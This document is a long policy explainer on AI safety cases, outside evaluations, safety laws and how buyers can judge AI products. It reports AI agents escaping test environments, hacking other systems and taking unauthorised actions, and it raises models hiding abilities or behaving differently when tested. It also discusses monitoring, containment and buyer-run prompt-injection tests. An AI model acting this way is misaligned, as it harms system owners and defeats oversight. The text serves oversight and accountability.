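| D. The safeguards block useful help | Weeks of attacks by experts on the finished product | A jailbreak that works on most questions |
| E. The company would fix new weaknesses before anyone could exploit them | Records of how fast it fixed earlier ones | Slow repairs, or theft of the model |

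The developer can argue that the model has too little ability to matter, which requires A, B and C. If B fails, the developer can use A, D and E to argue that the safeguards are good enough. It should change the main claim to "This product does not materially help a novice", because the model itself does help one. A developer can hardly make this second argument for an open-weight model.

The evidence for B shows how easily a result can fall short of a claim. Suppose 100 novices use the model and 100 use only search, and 7% of the first group and 5% of the second complete the tasks. The difference is 2 points, comfortably below the limit of 5. The usual 95% confidence interval, which shows the range of effects that fit the data, is

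2 ± 1.96 × √(7 × 93 ÷ 100 + 5 × 95 ÷ 100) = 2 ± 6.6 points

The real effect could therefore be as high as 8.6 points. The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" without having shown that the model's help is below the limit. With 1,000 novices in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to 2.1 points and the top of the range to 4.1, which would support B. A trial that size would be expensive, so a developer might reasonably combine a smaller one with other evidence, but it should explain how.

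Confidence in a safety argument falls with each claim it depends on. If an argument needs three claims to be right, each has a 90% chance of being right, and errors in them are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. A developer that is "highly confident" in every part of a long argument may therefore not be justified in being highly confident in its conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, doubts that AI companies are ready for arguments of this kind. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions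 and judge whether the investigators did good work.

This objection is strongest for loss of control, where nobody can run anything like the trial with novices. Even there, writing out the argument makes it easier to see which evidence is missing. But a neat diagram can make weak evidence look strong, so a reader should spend most of their time on the right-hand column of the table, especially if the developer left it blank.

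### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Ideally these would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

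OpenAI went further on 18 November, when it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required a review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. It also described some safeguards that a safety case could cite: frontier training runs have no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

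Reviews at these earlier stages are valuable because a model can do harm before anyone can buy it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But the announcement only describes a process, and a buyer still needs to see a safety case or hear from an outsider who has seen one. The 35-second figure, for example, is precise enough to test, but it is measured from when somebody gives the order, and the time it takes to notice the problem may matter far more.

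OpenAI also decides for itself whether its argument is good enough, which is the main difference from affirmative safety, where a regulator decides. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the evidence. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published two days before the announcement, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company.

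### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report is the most developed public example of such an argument. It covers three dangers: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as of 15 July "low", up from "very low" in February, though it thought the evidence might still have justified "very low".

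Anthropic based the misalignment argument on eight claims. It considered its models unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and expected little harm from the misalignment it already knew about. It thought it very unlikely that a model was severely misaligned in all situations without anyone having noticed, and expected little harm from misalignment that appeared only in particular situations. Its defences would probably prevent a catastrophe if one of these narrower problems arose, but it rated them only "somewhat likely" to work against a model that was misaligned in all situations. The last two claims were that Anthropic had considered the right dangers, and that there was little risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned.

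The defences are weakest against hidden misalignment in all situations, so a lot depends on the claim that this is very unlikely. Anthropic supported the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Moderately good pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they have different weaknesses. But a model that recognised when it was being tested could undermine more than one of these pieces at once, and Anthropic listed this among the limitations.

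METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any of the text. It removed nothing, and its comments led to minor edits that did not change the conclusions.

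The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

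These conclusions are consistent, because a model may not yet be capable of causing a catastrophe even if its developer couldn't tell whether it would try. But reassurance based on limited capabilities doesn't last as models improve, so a buyer can't assume that METR's agreement applies to the later Claude Fable 5.2 without separate evidence about that model. The doubts about the methods still apply unless Anthropic has improved those methods.

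Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to these criticisms beyond its comments before publication. It did give METR far more access for its next piece of work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

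METR had more access for its November companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), than for the October review. According to the study, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the hidden material had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers can follow the whole argument of the October review, whose evaluators saw fairly little, but they have to rely much more on METR's judgement for the November study.

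### Whether companies act on bad findings

An outside review does little good if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence of what companies did after such reviews. The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. They drew 1,120 separate findings from these reports and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

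Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company published a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

This demanding definition excludes undocumented fixes. If a company repaired a flaw the day after reading a report but never mentioned the repair, or announced it without crediting the evaluator, the flaw would still be among the 154. Companies have some reason to keep quiet, since describing a fix can help attackers find other weaknesses. Outsiders can't work out from public documents how many problems companies left unsolved, so the 86% shouldn't be read as the unsolved share. The other 25 problems had documented remedies, but those remedies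 may not have worked.

A buyer who finds an alarming report about a product usually cannot tell from public sources whether the provider has dealt with it. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules on responses, repairs and follow-up checks would make companies' behaviour more consistent.

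Some companies already publish part of this information. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems or the live internet during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names the institute's report and attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also describes changes made over the following month.

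If a provider has not publicly responded to an adverse report, a buyer should ask what it changed and when, and whether the evaluator who found the problem has tested the new version. A provider that fixed the flaw quietly can answer these questions confidentially, without giving attackers useful information.

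## Finding out what laws and commitments require

A provider can refuse to tell a buyer what it did about a bad finding, but some laws now require the largest developers to publish part of that information. As of early December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States makes developers prove that a general-purpose model is safe before they release it. Most of the new rules require them to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The EU also expects outsiders to evaluate the most capable models, with exceptions, and Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028.

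Summaries of these laws can differ from the texts, so they are worth checking. The law firm Skadden's guide *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's law as applying to disasters affecting 100 people and to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold for disasters at more than 50 people and has no minimum training cost.

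To work out what a law or commitment requires, a reader needs to know which models it covers, who has to test them, and whether an outsider must take part. The reader also needs to know what the developer has to publish, who judges the evidence, and what happens if the developer provides none.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market but requires safety evaluations only for those with "systemic risk". A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find.

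The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers must comply with them, either by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other appropriate methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Future of Life Institute lists two exceptions, one for models comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, and one for companies that can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

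Both exceptions make sense but are easy to apply too broadly. A minor update hardly needs a new outside test, but a company could also call a much more capable model "comparably safe". Evaluators are scarce, so a company that starts looking two weeks before a release will probably fail to find one. The Commission would then have to decide whether the company had made a reasonable effort.

How much access evaluators should get is also open to dispute. The Code's examples include access to a model's reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. But in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

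Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, providers send the full safety report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. So a buyer who finds nothing on a provider's website can't conclude that the regulator has no report.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). It can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model, so staying silent is much riskier than under the American laws.

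The first big test of the Act may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine the models sold to customers but not the tests in which earlier versions escaped.

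### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

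A large developer has to publish and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers and protects its models from theft. With each new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's languages and intended uses.

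The law requires a new report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but each developer sets the criteria for "substantially" in its own framework. Whether a product like GPT-5.4 Pro needs its own report therefore depends largely on OpenAI's criteria. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 but may have trouble detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

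New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's text but has a few stricter terms. Developers must describe their frameworks "in detail" and report a critical incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. They can be fined up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the state's financial regulator can also make rules, so the duties may become more specific.

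In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. The statement consists of the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, so the requirement resembles the "no data, no market" rule for chemicals only in form. Illinois has copied New York's rule, with a fine of $1,000 a day.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Levi and colleagues, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit start a year later. Its size thresholds match California's.

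The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, so the auditor is a second party, although the act uses the term "third party". Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

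Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from another law firm, describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. That improves on California's law, but the auditor checks compliance rather than safety. Suppose a developer's framework promises one automated test for biological risk before each release. If the developer runs the test, the auditor should find that it complied, even if biologists think the test is useless. A competitor that promises ten good tests and runs nine would have to explain the missing one. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

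### Company policies and the White House Accord

Companies were writing safety policies before any of these laws existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published by December 2025, although twenty companies had promised one at or after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

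The leading policies give companies wide discretion over outside testing. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise of evaluations by "external parties as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise to work with third parties "when available and feasible". The state laws can hold a company to its own policy, but they add little when the promise is this loose, because a company that invited no outside evaluators could argue that it had complied.

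The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It applies to current AI systems too, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. The auditors could use that month to learn how each company works, but they would have no common standard for any conclusions they reached.

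If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the deadlines are voluntary, so a company can miss one without breaking the law. An audit of internal controls also assesses how well a company manages itself, and doesn't have to include any model tests.

### The proposed standards body and the federal bills

Many people now want more permanent arrangements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American plans from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. The plans include audits like the one in Illinois, licensed private verifiers, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and evaluators inside companies.

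Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for a single organisation in July 2026. He wanted an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under government supervision. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

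A shared body could stop each developer from picking its own evaluator. But FINRA has power over brokers because the law generally requires those who deal with the public to join it. Without similar legal backing, an AI body could fail a model and the company could still release it. If the leading developers paid for the body and chose its board, it would still depend on the industry, as the proposed common fund for evaluators would.

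The main federal bill takes the approach of licensing verifiers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI supports it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations into three tiers:

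| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

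The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Unlike the Illinois auditor, it would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test closely resembles the rule for weighing harm against delay, and it would be just as hard to agree on the values. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

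The federal bill would also cover more incidents because it has no injury condition. Under the state laws, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so a similar incident would qualify under the state laws only on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. However, the federal bill would let the Commerce Department raise the size thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the department couldn't extend the rules to cover them.

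The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. ML Strategies, a consultancy, reports that the draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft's main duties would also lapse after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a narrower bill from March that would make the largest developers disclose how they train their models.

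None of these is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### When no specific rule applies

Without a specific rule, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop the model. A regulator, for example, has to show that the company broke some other law.

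On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

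The warnings are useful evidence that the companies know about the danger. But the non-profits also have to persuade the court that developing the models is legally unfair and that a halt is the right remedy. If the evidence leaves the judge undecided, the companies win and development continues. The companies don't have to produce a convincing safety case, or even one evaluation, unless the non-profits first make a case that needs answering.

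The suit could still uncover evidence, because each side in an American civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other, but this would be a slow and expensive way to obtain a test result. A group that had only noticed a missing safety report would have even fewer options. The New York and Illinois laws don't let private citizens sue over violations, so the group would have to persuade the state's attorney general to act.

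### Models and products outside the rules

Most AI products fall outside the rules on frontier models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations is above the EU's threshold but below every American one, and a small biology model could be below them all.

Most of these duties also don't apply to companies that build products on other companies' models. OpenAI has to report on the models behind HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot doesn't have to report on the agent itself, because it didn't train a frontier model. The EU Code's safety chapter covers providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Other laws apply to products, including the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. But even if every frontier developer complied perfectly, many of the gaps in the AI Agent Index would remain.

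Open-weight models are partly covered. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the EU exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. The state laws have no exemption for open weights, but California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more computing than the threshold. Someone who downloads a powerful model and cheaply removes its safeguards therefore has no duties under these laws.

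Laws can cover foreign developers but are hard to enforce against them. New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates in the state, so a large Chinese company could have to submit a report. If it had no American office, the attorney general would struggle to collect a fine, and nobody could recall copies that users had already downloaded. The six companies with deadlines under the White House Accord are all American.

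The state laws also leave out most kinds of harm. To count as a "catastrophic risk", a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property losses. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, probably doesn't qualify, and neither does a browser agent that leaks one company's accounts. Someone choosing office software may therefore learn very little from these reports about the failures they are most likely to see, even if they learn a lot about biological weapons.

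### Objections to audit duties

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) supports outside testing but warns that a badly designed audit system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

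An audit protects a company when customers and judges treat it as proof of care, even if the auditor examined very little. Some proposals would write that protection into law. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), California's SB 813 was originally designed to protect companies from some legal claims if they volunteered to be certified by an independent verifier. Someone injured by a certified product might then have had to overcome that protection as well as a lack of evidence. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor was amending it to set standards for outside assessments.

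Fathom, the group behind this idea, argues that certification would hold companies to a higher standard than they face now. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom member writes that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it. That reliance is a good argument for outside checks but not for limiting lawsuits. Illinois requires an audit and expressly preserves people's existing legal rights.

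An audit can also fail because it has no consequences. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her examples included a duty to fix deficiencies and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. The Belfer Center searched for companies' responses to adverse findings and found few, which supports her view.

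Opponents of mandates argue that the science of evaluation isn't ready. It is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, according to the center's survey, and a law could lock in bad tests. This is a serious objection to the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would have to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It matters less for Illinois, where an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without judging how good the test is. That kind of audit is easier to require, but the public learns less about safety from it.

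There may also be too few auditors. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed annual audits until 2030 so that the auditing industry could grow. The final law dropped the audits. Illinois lawmaker Daniel Didech was more optimistic. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that he said small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. Accounting firms know how to check records and internal controls, but they would need to hire people who can tell whether a safety test was run properly.

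The differences between state rules, which companies also complain about, are small so far. The three state laws share most of their wording, and companies can use a system card as the required report under each. The Illinois audit is the main extra burden, and a federal law requiring a similar audit could remove the duplication.

### The rules side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill.

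| Rule and start date | Models covered | Who tests, and must an outsider? | What the public sees | Who judges | If the developer shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code; in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ calculations | Provider; the Code adds outsiders, with two exceptions | At most a summary of the safety report | European Commission | Fines, or limits on sale |
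| California SB 53; January 2026 | Above 10²⁶; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developer, under its own framework; no outsider required | Framework and risk summaries | Attorney general and courts | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act; January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, with a more detailed framework | State office, attorney general and courts | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
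| Illinois SB 315; January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Same as California | Developer; an outsider audits compliance every year | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Auditor, then attorney general and courts | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Six companies have deadlines | Outside auditors, whom the companies hire | Nothing by law | No regulator with power to enforce it | No legal penalty |
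| FRONTIER Act; not law | Above 10²⁶, in three tiers | Developer; outside audits for large developers and licensed verifiers for the largest | Reports on models, frameworks and redacted audits | Verifiers, Commerce Department and courts | Penalty of up to $1 million a day |
| No specific rule | Everything else | Nobody has to | Whatever the developer chooses | A court, if somebody sues | The product stays on sale |

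## Deciding whether an evaluation gap should change a purchase

A buyer can respond to an evaluation gap without waiting for a new law, by asking for better evidence, putting conditions in the contract or choosing another product. But a buyer who refused every product with a gap would have little left to choose from, since the AI Agent Index had no information about outside testing for 23 of its 30 agents. Most buyers therefore need a response between ignoring the gap and rejecting the product.

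### What a buyer can do

The options run from the weakest to the strongest:

| Option | What the buyer does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for disclosure | Requests the system card and any outside test reports | Every purchase; enough alone if a failure would be cheap and easy to undo |
| Score the evidence | Gives safety evidence a share of the marks when comparing offers | Several similar products compete |
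| Make testing a contract condition | Requires a named test by a set date, with a right to leave | The buyer has bargaining power, and little can go wrong before the result arrives |
| Run its own tests | Tries the product on its own tasks and data | The danger depends on the buyer's tools, data or users |
| Limit the use | Removes permissions or requires a person's approval | The product is useful, but nobody could undo some of its possible failures |
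| Refuse | Buys something else, or nothing | The possible harm is severe and limits can't contain it, or a good substitute exists |

A buyer can request disclosure in a single email. It should ask who ran each test, on which version of the model, for which risk, by what method and with what result. It should also say what will happen if the seller gives no substantive answer, since otherwise the seller may send only marketing material.

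An organisation can choose a tool to draft newsletters without an independent safety evaluation, because an editor will delete any silly mistakes. A clinic needs more evidence before choosing a tool that suggests drug doses, because a patient may take the wrong dose before anyone notices.

Limiting how a model is used can turn a permanent failure into one that somebody can fix. An agent that can only prepare payments may still pick the wrong supplier, but the money stays in the account until an employee approves the transfer. The employee needs enough time to check each payment, because someone who approves 300 a day will soon stop reading them.

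The company considering Manus could let it research property on public websites straight away, but wait for the seller's test results before letting it screen job applications. A mistake about a flat might waste an hour, while an agent that screens applicants unfairly could reject hundreds of them before anyone complained.

Substitutes matter more than buyers may expect. In the earlier rule for weighing harm against delay, a product that brought a benefit of 1 if safe and a loss of 19 if not was worth approving when the chance of harm was below 5%. Suppose a well-tested rival offers 0.9 of the same benefit at negligible risk. The untested product is now worth choosing only if

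1 − 20p > 0.9

so the chance of harm, p, has to be below 0.5%. The product is no more dangerous than before, but the buyer gives up very little by refusing it.

A buyer's own tests are best for dangers that come from its own set-up. For example, a buyer whose AI agent processes invoices could hide a harmless instruction in one and see whether the agent obeys. This takes an afternoon and checks for a weakness that a test of the underlying model could miss. Almost no buyer can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Buyers with the same need can also split the cost of a test, so a $50,000 evaluation shared by 50 hospitals would cost each one $1,000.

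Because the product can change after purchase, the contract should name the version, require notice before the provider replaces it or weakens its safeguards, and let the buyer test again and leave without a penalty. A small company will rarely persuade a large provider to change its standard contract, so it may have to limit how it uses the product or choose a different seller.

### Scoring two models

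When several products compete, the buyer can give safety evidence a share of the marks. In this invented example, model A scores 90 out of 100 for capability and 20 for safety evidence, while model B scores 82 and 80. If w is the weight given to evidence, the totals are

A = 90(1 − w) + 20w = 90 − 70w

B = 82(1 − w) + 80w = 82 − 2w

B wins when w is above 8 ÷ 68, or about 12%.

| Weight on evidence | Model A | Model B |
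|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 82 |
| 10% | 83 | 81.8 |
| 20% | 76 | 81.6 |
| 40% | 62 | 81.2 |

A small weight on safety evidence decides the winner because the two offers have similar capability scores but very different evidence scores. Changing the weight from 10% to 15% changes which offer wins, even though a purchasing committee might see both as much the same modest allowance for safety. The committee should test its weights on made-up offers before publishing the weights, and it shouldn't adjust them once the real offers arrive.

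The weight given to evidence also determines whether A's seller has any reason to test. At 10%, A wins with almost no evidence. At 20%, A's capability contributes 72 points and B's total is 81.6, so A needs an evidence score above 48 to beat B. A credible outside evaluation might then be enough to win the next contract.

A minimum evidence score of 40 excludes A however the scores are weighted, and would do so even if A scored 100 for capability. Minimums suit dangers that convenience can't make up for. But sellers will aim to score just above the minimum, and an overall score can hide the gap that matters. A seller could reach 40 with excellent tests for bias and none for prompt injection. For an agent with access to company accounts, the minimum should therefore apply specifically to prompt injection tests.

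The evidence score should also reflect who ran the tests, since a provider's own results deserve fewer marks than an independent evaluator's. The buyer needs a separate score for what the tests found, because a model that outsiders tested thoroughly and found dangerous should still get a high evidence score.

### What American federal agencies have to do

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells most federal agencies how to buy AI. Its main memo on this is M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), issued by OMB director Russell Vought. The memo has applied to new solicitations, the documents that invite companies to bid, since the end of September 2025.

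Under this memo, agencies must test competing products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and the contract must let them keep testing afterwards. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use its own data, which should resemble real use as closely as possible and be inaccessible to the vendor. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must monitor this closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to check, where practicable.

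A private company could copy most of these terms. The memo also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor go back to the old version if the new one falls short. This would deal with many of the problems caused by replacing a tested model with an untested one.

The main weakness is the word "practicable", which an agency in a hurry can use to justify doing less. The memo also excludes the intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, and common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is only a minor feature.

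The second memo, M-26-04, is Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and covers the purchase of large language models. Agencies must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and some combination of model, system and data cards. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests.

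M-26-04 focuses on truthfulness and political neutrality and sets no minimum for what a card must contain about safety, so a vendor could submit a card with no safety results and still meet the request. But a footnote allows agencies to use these disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, as long as the solicitation includes the relevant criteria. An agency could therefore score safety evidence now.

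Neither memo requires a safety test by an outsider. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should add the new terms to those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them.

A third memo, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI after buying it (Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025)). It has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that are the main basis for decisions about someone's housing, insurance or access to public services. According to The National Law Review, agencies must pause or stop using such a system if it doesn't meet the memo's minimum requirements.

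OMB's published list still included all three memos in July 2026, with no replacements. M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### The new contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has gone further than the memos. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA's new AI clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and suspend the model at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safeguards.

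The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause also takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, which should stop a provider from using its ordinary ban on bypassing safeguards to block the government's tests.

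The clause allows the government to test but doesn't require it to. It covers only automated assessments, which can miss dangers that an expert attacker would find. Because the notice period is seven days, an agency could use a weakened model for a week without knowing.

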